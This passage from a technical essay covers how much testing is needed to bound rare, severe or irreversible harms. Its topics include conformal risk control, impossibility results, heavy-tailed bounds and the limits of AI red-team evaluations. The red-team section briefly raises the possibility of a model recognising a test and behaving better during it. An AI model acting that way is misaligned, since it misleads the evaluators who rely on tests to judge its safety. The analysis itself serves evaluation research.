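ceiling / (n + 1) ≤ limit, or n ≥ ceiling / limit − 1.

For a ceiling on harm of 10 million and a limit on expected harm of 0.1, the calibration set must contain at least 99,999,999 cases. With fewer, no result could justify any setting except the most cautious one. If the set contains one catastrophe at the chosen setting, the minimum rises to 199,999,999.

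A team could find detector B's catastrophic error with far fewer tests. The error happens once in a million decisions, so a test of about 3 million has a 95% chance of including it at least once. That is still about a thousand times the 2,995 cases needed to certify an error rate of 0.1%. If no catastrophe occurred in those 3 million cases, the test would show only that catastrophes happen at most about once in a million decisions. That rate still allows an expected harm of 10 units, 100 times the limit.

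| Goal, with a ceiling of 10 million | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Certify an error rate of 0.1% (clean test) | 2,995 |
| See detector B's costly error at least once, with 95% probability | about 3 million |
| Conformal risk control, limit 0.1 (harmless calibration set) | 99,999,999 |
| Least possible for any 95% bound of 0.1 (harmless test) | about 300 million |
| Empirical Bernstein bound of 0.1 (harmless test) | about 861 million |
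| Hoeffding bound of 0.1 (harmless test) | about 1.5 × 10^16 |

### Extensions of conformal risk control

Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether their method could control the tail average, the average over the worst share of cases. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, showed that it can. Using separate data, the team first picks a cut-off t. It then replaces each harm L with

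t + max(0, L − t) / (1 − b),

where b is the level of the tail average, such as 99%. The average of the new quantity is never below the tail average, whatever the cut-off, so the team can apply the conformal rule to it.

The same formula applies to the ceiling. With a cut-off of 0 and a level of 99%, the ceiling rises from 10 million to 1 billion, so keeping the tail average below 0.1 takes at least 9,999,999,999 calibration cases. Keeping it below 10 takes at least 99,999,999, the same number as keeping the expected harm below 0.1.

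In practice, the ceiling may come from the data, as it did in one of their experiments. A program forecasts electricity prices and decides when a large battery should charge and discharge, and the method limits the tail average of the operator's financial losses. Yeh and colleagues set the ceiling at 100 because no loss in their training and validation data exceeded it. The measured tail average stayed within its limit in their tests, but the guarantee holds only if no loss can exceed the ceiling. Electricity prices sometimes spike, and a spike larger than any in the data could cause a loss above 100.

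The conformal rule can go badly wrong without the assumption that more caution never increases harm, which fails when false alarms count as harm along with misses. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, explain why with a simple case in which every setting but the safest is bad. For example, suppose that 100 settings each fail on 20% of cases, the limit is 10%, and the team has 50 calibration cases. Each bad setting has only about a 1.9% chance of looking acceptable, but if they fail independently, there is an 85% chance that at least one of them does. The rule then picks a bad setting, so the expected failure rate is about 17%.

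Aldirawi and colleagues prove that with m settings the expected harm exceeds the limit by at most

ceiling × [√(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2 × √(2n × ln(2m)))].

With a ceiling of 1, 100 settings and 10,000 cases, the excess is at most 0.018. With a ceiling of 10 million, bringing that bound down to 0.1 takes 3.2 × 10^16 cases, because the number of cases needed again grows with the square of the ceiling. They prove that the rate at which the excess shrinks can't be improved for this rule, but their proof holds the ratio of limit to ceiling fixed. Far fewer cases might therefore be enough when the limit is tiny compared with the ceiling. They also develop a version that uses the variance.

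*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead measures how much the expected loss changes when one case joins or leaves the calibration set, and calls a method stable if the change is small. A stable method keeps to the limit if the team tightens its target by the size of that change. The main theorem doesn't need a ceiling on the loss, but the team has to show that its method is stable, and the paper's general results for doing so assume losses between 0 and 1. The ceiling therefore still matters, because adding one case that does 10 million units of harm to a set of a million raises the average by about 10.

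Yeh and colleagues make better use of the ceiling in conformal risk control by letting it depend on the setting, since a cautious setting may cap the harm at a lower level. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, found that the method usually leaves part of the permitted harm unused. They calculate the unused part for each possible next case and choose a less cautious setting that uses some of it. In an image classification test with a limit of 15%, the original rule had an average loss of 14.21%, and repeated rounds of their correction raised it to 14.95%. The classifier answers with a set of possible labels, and the average set shrank from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

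In the same paper, Bai and Ramdas explain why this kind of guarantee needs a ceiling. They take any n + 1 cases and treat each in turn as the next case, with the rest as the calibration set. They prove that a rule is valid for all exchangeable data exactly when the harms the cases do in that role never add up to more than (n + 1) times the limit. So no single case can do more harm than that at the setting the rule chooses. With a limit of 0.1 and a million calibration cases, the rule must choose a setting at which the worst possible case does at most about 100,000 units of harm.

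A team can reduce the amount of testing by limiting the harm a decision can do. If a payment system refers every transfer above 1,000 units to a human reviewer, and the worst mistake on the rest costs 1,000, the minimum number of calibration cases falls from 99,999,999 to 9,999. If the team only assumes the limit, the calculation gives the same small number, but the bound on expected harm is not guaranteed.

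### Systems that must almost never fail

Engineers faced similar numbers long before conformal methods existed. Aviation authorities expected catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could show by testing that software meets such a standard. Showing it at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

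Butler and Finelli also considered a common remedy, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If the versions failed independently, we could multiply their moderate failure rates to get a very small one. But experiments had found that separately written versions tend to fail on the same inputs, and they argued that demonstrating independence at this level would take as much testing as demonstrating the reliability itself.

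In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure they should give the system a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. The chance that it will run for as long again is therefore only 50%. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how engineers built the system, which is hard to translate into a probability as small as one in a billion.

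Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for driverless cars in their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

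These results still hold, although fleets have grown faster than the example assumed. Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles, almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their figure assumes no deaths, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

### What a clean red-team result establishes

Developers of language models face the same problem when they report red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. If a model gives no harmful answers, six of the eight sets are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 prompts needed to rule out 0.1%. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of giving none on the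 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular set.

Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. A clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. It cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. Even a clean result on 100,000 independent prompts can't halve the odds that the harm rate is a given value rather than half that value, if the given value is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Our limit of 0.1 allows a catastrophe rate of one in 100 million, which is about 1,400 times lower than that.

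In Kaur's calculation, severity affects how strong the evidence a developer demands should be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. A clean test must then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100, which takes 9,203 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If releasing an unsafe model were 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the number of prompts would only double, because the harm rate to be ruled out stays the same. Under a limit on expected harm, by contrast, a harm that is ten times as bad must be ten times as rare.

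Testing usually takes more prompts than the formulas suggest, because test prompts are not independent. Many are variations on the same template, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. By a standard correction, if a set has 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, 1,000 prompts give only about as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur warns that it is even easier to mistake dependent prompts for independent ones when the testers are human. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer, has run only one trial.

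### Estimating rare events without waiting for them

A reasonable objection to all these numbers is that they assume testers draw cases as they come and learn from each one only how much harm it did. Testers can instead deliberately look for cases where the system does harm, or measure how close it came to doing harm.

Kaur argues that a test's value depends on how much more often it finds harm in an unsafe model than in an acceptable one. Suppose a red-team exercise finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One exercise that finds none then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factof nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. To establish the 90% figure, testers have to try the exercise on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result. The figure would also be too high for a model that recognises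 the exercise as a test and behaves better during it.

Importance sampling uses the same idea to estimate a rate. Testers draw dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then weight each result by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the test. Suppose catastrophes can happen only in a recognisable kind of case that makes up one in 10,000 decisions. Detector B's costly error, which happens once in a million decisions, then occurs in 1% of those cases. A test drawn only from them has a 95% chance of finding the error within 299 cases, compared with 3 million when testing ordinary decisions. To show that catastrophes happen at most once in 100 million decisions overall, the team needs about 30,000 of these cases without a catastrophe, compared with 300 million ordinary ones.

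The saving depends on knowing how often this kind of case occurs and on all catastrophes falling within it. If these cases actually make up one in 1,000 decisions, the true limit on expected harm is ten times the calculated one. If some catastrophes happen in other cases, the test gives no evidence about them. Kaur gives the extreme version of this second problem, in which a model does harm only on inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of its use. A clean test then places no limit on the harm the model will do.

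The weights are most reliable when the system under test sets the probabilities itself. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to decide how far a new version of a system may depart from an old one known to be safe. The method records the old version's actions and the harm they did, then weights each action by how much more or less likely the new version is to take it. Both probabilities are known exactly, so the only assumption is that the world will respond to each action as it did before. The method also limits how much more likely the new version may be than the old one to take any action. If that limit is a factor of 10, one harm can count ten times, so the effective ceiling rises from 10 million to 100 million. The old version must also have been used enough to reveal its rare harms.

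Another way is to extrapolate from near misses. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, so testers can measure how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer even if none appears during the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities, using extreme value theory, and extends it to forecast how often prompts in real use will be more dangerous than any in the test. The researchers report that the method predicted the frequency of behaviours that had not appeared in their evaluations. A forecast based on a lognormal curve underestimated the extremes only moderately, but it greatly underestimated how often the behaviours would occur.

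Extrapolating means assuming that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data, which a small test can't verify. Suppose one decision in 1,000 does more than 100 units of harm, and one in 10,000 does more than 200. An exponential tail and a power law with an index of about 3.3 both fit these rates. Under the exponential, harm exceeds 1,000 units about once in a trillion decisions, compared with about once in 2 million under the power law. In a test of 10,000 cases, about ten would exceed 100 units and one would exceed 200, which is too few to tell the two curves apart.

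## What can be guaranteed when harm has no known upper limit?

Nearly every bound on expected harm so far has needed an upper limit on harm, which is often unknown. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that some knowledge of this kind is necessary.

Suppose a team wants a method that turns test results into a 95% upper bound on expected harm, and the method has to work for every possible distribution of harm with a finite average. Bahadur and Savage's theorem implies that any such method must return infinity at least 95% of the time, even for a detector that never does any harm and even after a trillion tests.

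### An outcome too rare to show up

The proof works by adding a rare disaster. Take detector A, whose expected harm is 0.01 units per decision, and imagine a copy of it that behaves identically except that, with probability 10^−8, a decision does 10^12 units of harm. The disaster adds

10^−8 × 10^12 = 10,000

units to the copy's expected harm. The chance that a million tests of the copy all miss the disaster is (1 − 10^−8)^1,000,000, or about 99%. When they miss it, the results look exactly like results from A.

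If the team's method is valid for the copy, it must give a bound of at least 10,000 in at least 95% of the copy's test runs. Only about 1% of the copy's runs contain the disaster, so in about 94% of them the method gives a bound of at least 10,000 with no disaster in the data. Those data could equally have come from A, so the method must also give A a bound of at least 10,000 about 94% of the time. A bound of 10,000 is a million times A's true expected harm.

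A disaster of 10^15 units would raise the bound to 10 million, and a larger one would raise it further. Running more tests doesn't help either. For n tests, we can give the disaster a probability of 0.01/n and a size of n million units, so that it still goes unseen 99% of the time and adds 10,000 units to the average harm. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the general theorem the same way, by mixing a tiny share of one huge value into an arbitrary distribution.

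The argument holds even when harm is finite. The copy's worst outcome is 10^12 units, so its average harm, average squared harm and all higher moments (the averages of higher powers of harm) are finite. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, point out that the theorem holds even if we know that every moment is finite. The team would need to know how large the moments can be.

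A method that always gives a finite answer has a guaranteed confidence level of zero. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof. Suppose the method reports a bound of 1,000 units after a million tests without any harm. A system that is harmless except for the disaster above has an expected harm of 10,000, but 99% of its test runs will show no harm. The method will report 1,000 in those runs, so its "95% bound" is wrong 99% of the time.

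Standard statistical software gives finite answers anyway. The bootstrap, a popular technique, estimates the uncertainty of an average by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed one. If every observed harm is zero, every redrawn harm is also zero, and the resulting interval has zero width. Romano and Wolf explain that such methods reach the right confidence level for any fixed distribution as the data accumulate. But the amount of data they need depends on the distribution, which the team doesn't know.

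The theorem is also one-sided when the data can't be negative, as with harm. A rare disaster can make the true average much higher than the test suggests, but nothing comparable can make it much lower. So a test can show that a system is at least so harmful. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that one such method, which Wang and Zhao proposed in 2003, is valid for any number of tests. To check whether expected harm could be as low as m, divide each recorded harm by m to get x, and calculate the smallest value of

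Π 1 / (1 − t + t × x)

over all t between 0 and 1, where Π means multiplying over all the tests. If the result is below 5%, the team can reject m at 95% confidence. Suppose a million tests of detector B include its one error of 10 million units and its 999 errors of 10 units. The formula then shows that B's expected harm is at least about 0.2 units per decision. That is far below the true figure of 10.01, but it is enough to fail B against the limit of 0.1 used for the test calculations earlier.

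### Why the error rate is different

The mixing argument fails for the error rate because the 0-1 loss can't exceed 1. Adding an outcome with a probability of 10^−8 raises the error rate by at most 10^−8, however severe the outcome. Certifying an error rate of 0.1% with 2,995 clean tests therefore requires no assumption about severity.

The same reasoning lets a team certify how often harm exceeds a threshold. Whether a decision does more than 1,000 units of harm is a yes-or-no question, so 2,995 tests without such a case show, with 95% confidence, that it happens at most once in 1,000 decisions. This also bounds the quantiles of harm, but not the tail average. The tail average is never smaller than expected harm, so a method that could bound it for every distribution would also bound expected harm, which Bahadur and Savage proved impossible.

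### Assuming a ceiling or imposing one

The most direct way around the theorem is to assume that harm has an upper limit. Romano and Wolf built an interval for the average of quantities with a known range that is valid at every sample size. As the sample grows, its width approaches that of the usual interval based on the normal distribution, so the guarantee adds almost no width in large samples. Anderson's older method, from 1967, is also valid but needs nearly six times as much data to reach the same width when the data are spread evenly over the range.

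The long run can be very long, though, as the minimum of 300 million tests for a ceiling of 10 million units showed.

A team without a ceiling could create one by truncation, recording every harm above some cap as equal to the cap. With a cap of 1,000 units, a bound of 0.1 requires only about 30,000 harmless tests, but it applies only to capped harm. Over a million decisions, B's capped harm is 9,990 for its ordinary errors plus 1,000 for its worst one, or 0.011 per decision. A's is 0.01. The two detectors look almost the same because truncation removes nearly all of the harm that distinguishes them.

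Truncating losses in the analysis is harmless only if actual losses have the same cap. A limit on the size of a payment can provide one. A limit on an insurer's liability caps only the insurer's loss, and the rest falls on somebody else.

### A limit on the mean squared harm

A weaker assumption is a limit on the mean squared harm, the average of the square of the harm per decision. Let L be the harm from a decision, and let I be 1 if the decision is an error and 0 otherwise. Since right answers do no harm, L is always equal to L × I. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The square of I is just I, whose average is the error rate, so

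expected harm ≤ √(error rate × mean squared harm).

For detector B, the mean squared harm is almost exactly 10^8, because its one error of 10 million units adds 10^14 to the sum of squares over a million decisions. Multiplying by the error rate of 0.001 and taking the square root gives a bound of about 316 units per decision. B's true expected harm is 10.01, so this bound is loose, but it is much closer than the 10,000 obtained from the ceiling. For A, the mean squared harm is 0.1 and the bound is 0.01, which equals its true expected harm. The inequality is tight when all errors are equally severe and gets looser as their severity becomes more unequal.

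We can replace the square with any power p greater than 1. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy-Schwarz, then gives

expected harm ≤ (error rate)^(1 − 1/p) × (average of L^p)^(1/p).

For B, the bound is about 10^(4 − 3/p), which is 100 when p is 1.5, 316 when p is 2, and about 1,778 when p is 4. As p grows, the bound approaches 10,000, which is what the ceiling gives. The ceiling is therefore the extreme case of a limit on a moment, and a limit on a lower moment gives B a tighter bound.

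A limit on the mean squared harm also limits how much the unseen disaster in the mixing argument can add to expected harm. If the mean squared harm is at most 10^8, an outcome with probability 10^−8 can add at most √(10^−8 × 10^8), or 1 unit. The disaster of 10^12 units, with that probability, would raise the mean squared harm to 10^16, so the limit excludes it.

Testing can't establish this limit either, so it has to come from knowledge of what the system can do in the world. The mean squared harm is the average of an unbounded quantity, so the theorem applies to it as well, and a million tests would have a 99% chance of missing the disaster that breaks the limit. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists other quantities that data alone can't bound, including the variance and the largest possible value.

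Even assumptions about a distribution's shape can exclude a lot. One method, by Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, needs a limit on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The kurtosis of a rare outcome is roughly one divided by its probability, so it is about 1,000 for A's harm and about a million for B's. Assuming that the kurtosis is at most 10,000 therefore rules out B. *Can we have it all?* (2025), a paper on valid intervals for averages, acknowledges that some moment condition is necessary to escape the impossibility result.

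### A bound for heavy-tailed harm

Given a limit on a moment, a team can get a bound on expected harm from the average harm in its tests. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, report an inequality that Aminian proved the same year. It has three conditions when we apply it to harm:

- The n test cases are independent draws from one distribution.
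- Harm is never negative.
- For some power p greater than 1 and at most 2, the average of L^p is finite. Call it M.

Then for any margin t, the chance that true expected harm exceeds the test average by more than t is at most

exp(−[(p − 1)/p] × n × t^(p/(p − 1)) / M^(1/(p − 1))).

With p equal to 2, this becomes exp(−n × t² / (2M)), where M is the mean squared harm. To use it, the team needs an upper bound on M.

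For p equal to 2 the proof is short. For any x of at least 0, e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. Put x = λL, where λ is a positive number to be chosen later, and write μ for expected harm. Taking averages gives

average of e^(−λL) ≤ 1 − λμ + λ²M/2 ≤ exp(−λμ + λ²M/2).

Because the tests are independent, the expected value of exp(−λ × total harm over n tests) is at most exp(n × (−λμ + λ²M/2)). If the average harm in the tests falls short of μ by t or more, exp(−λ × total harm) is at least exp(−λn(μ − t)). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity is at least k times its expected value is at most 1/k. So the probability of this shortfall is at most exp(n × (−λt + λ²M/2)), and choosing λ = t/M gives the result.

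The inequality in the first step fails for negative x, so harm must not be negative. Large harms cause no difficulty, because an enormous harm in the test makes the average too high, which is an error on the safe side.

At 95% confidence the margin is √(2M × ln 20 / n), where M is the assumed limit on mean squared harm and n is the number of tests. Suppose a detector does no harm in any test and the team wants a bound of 0.1. The team needs 60 tests if it assumes that the mean squared harm is at most 0.1, as it is for detector A, and about 60 billion if it assumes a limit of 10^8, which detector B requires. It can't tell from 60 harmless tests which assumption is right.

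When harm has a heavier tail, a team may have to use a p below 2, and the margin then shrinks more slowly as tests accumulate. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests when p is 2, and 2,048 times as many when p is 1.1. For a power law, the average of L^p is finite only if p is below the tail index, so a tail with an index of 1.15 would need a p of about 1.1. If the index is below 1, as Taleb and colleagues estimate for wars and pandemics, expected harm is infinite unless harm has an upper limit.

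Eshima and colleagues extend the inequality from averages to other summaries of the data. They also prove a version that holds for every classifier in a large family at once, which a team needs if it uses the same data to choose a classifier and to bound its harm.

Other new work reduces how much an overly generous limit widens the confidence interval. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, 2026) constructs valid intervals from a known limit on any moment of order greater than 2. As data accumulate, their width depends more on the true variance and less on the assumed limit. In one experiment with thin-tailed data, the true standard deviation was half the assumed one, and after 1,000 observations the new interval was 0.77 times as wide as the classical one. A team could therefore assume a cautiously high limit and lose less precision.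 For a detector like B, though, nearly all the variance comes from an error that happens once in a million decisions, so the width will keep depending on the assumed limit until the test has included several such errors. A limit that is too low still makes the guarantee invalid.

### Averages that resist outliers

When harm has a heavy tail, an ordinary average is a poor estimate of expected harm because one extreme case can dominate it. Robust estimators, such as the median of means, are less sensitive to extreme values. The median of means splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages.

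Olivier Catoni proposed another, which Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*, use to train models. It passes each value's distance from the estimate through a function that grows only logarithmically, so that extreme values count for less than their full size. If the variance is at most a known number v, then for a large test the estimate is within about

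√(2v × ln(1/δ) / n)

of the true average with probability at least 1 − 2δ. That is about as accurate as an ordinary average would be if the data were normally distributed.

These estimators are dangerous if people look only at the estimate. If B makes its usual errors in a test of a million decisions, and the test is split into 25 blocks of 40,000, the block with the 10-million-unit error averages about 250 units and the others average about 0.01. The median of these averages is 0.01, the same as for detector A.

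Catoni's estimator does better if the team knows that the variance could be as high as 10^8. It then counts the worst error as about 7.4 million units and estimates 7.4 units of harm per decision, with a margin of 27 at 95% confidence. This range includes the true value of 10.01. If the team instead assumes that the variance is at most 1, the estimator counts the worst error as about 7,300 units and gives an estimate of 0.017 with a margin of 0.003. That assumption would look generous, because the variance is only about 0.1 without the worst error. But the resulting upper bound is about 500 times too low, even though the worst error was in the data.

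Eshima and colleagues note that bounding harm from above does not always require a robust estimator, because the ordinary average already works when losses can't be negative. Any catastrophe that occurs in the test also enters the ordinary average at its full size.

### Learning from heavy-tailed losses

It is simpler to give a guarantee for one fixed detector than for training, where a team uses the same data to pick the best of many candidates. Brownlees and colleagues propose picking the candidate with the lowest Catoni estimate. With N candidates, the error formula above has ln(N/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), so choosing among 1,000 candidates widens the margin by about 70%. The variance of the loss must be below the same known limit for every candidate. They also prove a bound for infinitely many candidates, but it requires that the losses of any two candidates never differ by more than a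 fixed amount on the same case. Their guarantees compare the chosen candidate with the best one available, which may itself be very harmful.

Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, explain that unbounded losses make training harder to analyse because a candidate may have an enormous loss on a tiny share of cases, and the data may include none of those cases. They give bounds assuming that some moment of order greater than 1 is limited for all candidates. Vladimir Vapnik had stated one-sided versions in his textbooks, but Cortes and colleagues found his proofs incorrect or incomplete and supplied full ones. Their bounds apply to importance sampling, where the weights can be unbounded even if the harm isn't.

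PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a classifier that a team draws at random from a distribution Q, which it chooses after seeing the data. The team must also fix a distribution P in advance. A version by Alquier and colleagues, which *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses, covers unbounded losses:

expected loss ≤ average loss on the data + (1/λ) × [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ].

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P, and λ is a positive number the team sets. Ψ depends on how far the average loss on the data can stray from the true average, which in turn depends on the unknown distribution. Heavy tails therefore cause difficulty only through Ψ, and a team needs another assumption to limit it. The paper assumes that each individual classifier's loss has a ceiling, which lets it apply Hoeffding's inequality. According to *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular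 Learning Theory* (2026), some bounds of this kind extend to losses whose tails shrink at least exponentially, but that excludes power laws. A 2019 bound by Holland requires limits on the second and third moments. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) points out that Holland's bound contains a term that can grow with the amount of data.

Less theory exists for training on the tail average. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes guarantees for learning with heavy-tailed losses as largely an open problem and contributes some new results.

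### Real harms are finite

One objection is that Bahadur and Savage's theorem never strictly applies, because every real harm has an upper limit. A company can't lose more than it owns, and an accident can't kill more people than there are.

But a ceiling helps only if the test is large compared with the ratio of the ceiling to the limit on expected harm. Suppose the ceiling is the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people, and we want to show with 95% confidence that a system causes at most one expected death per million decisions. That would take about 2.4 × 10^16 tests without a death, or roughly 760 years at a million tests a second, which is far more testing than anyone could actually do.

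The ceiling on harm is often uncertain as well. Suppose engineers are nearly sure that a system can't do more than 10 million units of harm, but see a one-in-1,000 chance that the ceiling is 10^12. The probability-weighted average of the two ceilings is about a billion units, and almost all of it comes from the one-in-1,000 case.

The fullest debate on this problem is among economists, about climate change. Martin Weitzman's 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* presents what he called a "dismal theorem". He argued that scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so even a careful estimate leaves a fat tail of very bad outcomes. He combined this with a standard way of valuing consumption, in which losses become worse without limit as consumption approaches zero. As disasters get more severe, their probability then falls more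 slowly than the loss they cause rises, so the expected loss is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost anything today to reduce the risk.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the result holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the utility of consumption falls without limit as people approach ruin. He argued that the second condition implies a society would pay nearly everything it has to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, and real societies don't behave like that. If the loss from ruin is very large but finite, the expected loss is finite too.

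Weitzman didn't take the infinite expected loss literally. His model included a floor on consumption, tied to the value people place on the survival of civilisation, which makes the loss finite. But he pointed out that the size of the loss then depends heavily on where the floor is, and that nobody has good evidence about where that is.

Nordhaus's objection to the infinite result is a good one, since unlimited loss was an assumption about values, not a finding about the climate. Weitzman's reply still matters to anyone choosing a harm ceiling. After 300 million tests without harm, a ceiling of 10 million units bounds expected harm at 0.1 units per decision, and a ceiling of 10 billion bounds it at 100.

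## What if a single error cannot be undone?

A bound on expected harm limits average harm, which is useful to someone who makes many decisions and can recover from the bad ones. But some errors rule out recovery. If a surgical robot kills a patient, later successful operations don't undo the death, and a firm that goes bankrupt doesn't collect next year's profits.

Suppose detector B's worst error, which happens once in a million decisions, is irreversible, so that no later good decision can make up for it. The chance of getting through a million decisions without it is (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one such error is about 63%, and after 3 million decisions it is about 95%.

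Average wealth can rise even when irreversible errors ruin most firms. Imagine 1,000 firms that each start with 10 million units and earn 20 units per decision. Each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out everything the firm has and closing it. After a million decisions each, about 632 firms have closed and the other 368 have 30 million units each. The average over all 1,000 is about 11 million, more than they started with.

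### Adding losses and multiplying chances

When people can recover from errors, it makes sense to add up the losses. Detector A's 1,000 errors of 10 units come to 10,000 units in whatever order they happen. With irreversible errors, what matters is the chance that none has happened yet, and those chances multiply. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error without anyone resetting them, gives the chance that a system is still in a recoverable state after t steps as

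(1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − ε_t),

where each ε is the chance of an irreversible error at that step, given that none has happened before. Because each chance is conditional in this way, the errors don't have to be independent. If every ε is at least some fixed positive number, however small, the product tends to zero and an irreversible error is certain in the long run.

Even if the risk of an irreversible error shrinks with every decision, the error may still be almost certain to happen eventually. Suppose the risk is 1/2 at the first decision, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. After 999 decisions, the average risk per decision is only about 0.65%, but the chance of having survived is 1 in 1,000. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never falls below one half, because these risks have a finite total and the first series doesn't.

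To keep the chance of an irreversible error below 1% over a million decisions, the risk per decision, if constant, would have to be no more than about one in 100 million. Certifying that rate takes about 300 million tests without an error.

### Regret

Online learning theory studies systems that make decisions one after another and have to perform well while they learn. It measures them by regret, which is how much less the learner achieved than the best available policy would have. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The usual guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T. If regret grows like √T, for example, it is 1,000 units after a million decisions and 10,000 after 100 million, so the average per decision falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

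This guarantee can hold despite any single mistake, because enough good decisions afterwards will dilute it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most methods with such guarantees essentially try all possible behaviours to see what works, which is safe only if no mistake is catastrophic. The guarantees therefore depend on the assumption that mistakes are recoverable.

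One such assumption is a limit on how much loss a single decision can cause. *Online Learning 3*, a post on learning to avoid catastrophes, notes that the regret of standard methods is often proportional to the gap between the best and worst achievable results. If the gap is 10 million units, a bound of gap × √T on total regret over T decisions allows an average of 10,000 units per decision after a million decisions. That average falls to 0.1 after 10^16 decisions.

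When actions change the learner's situation, researchers usually assume that somebody occasionally resets it to the start or that it can always return to any earlier situation. Another approach is to judge the learner only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes that, by this standard, an agent that destroys itself on the first step counts as optimal, since nothing it does afterwards could earn more. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, under mild conditions, that agents meeting the strong form of this standard must keep trying everything. As a result, every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

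### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a very simple form of this difficulty, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner faces two actions. One leads permanently to a place where it earns 1 unit at every later step, and the other leads permanently to a place where it earns nothing. The learner has no information about which action is which.

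The learner can only guess. With T decisions, a wrong guess loses T − 1 units, so the expected regret is (T − 1)/2, which grows in proportion to T. Trying an action first doesn't help, because the first try cannot be undone. Refusing to choose, where that is possible, doesn't help either, because the learner then gives up Heaven. Some outside knowledge is necessary, as it is for bounding expected harm from a fixed sample.

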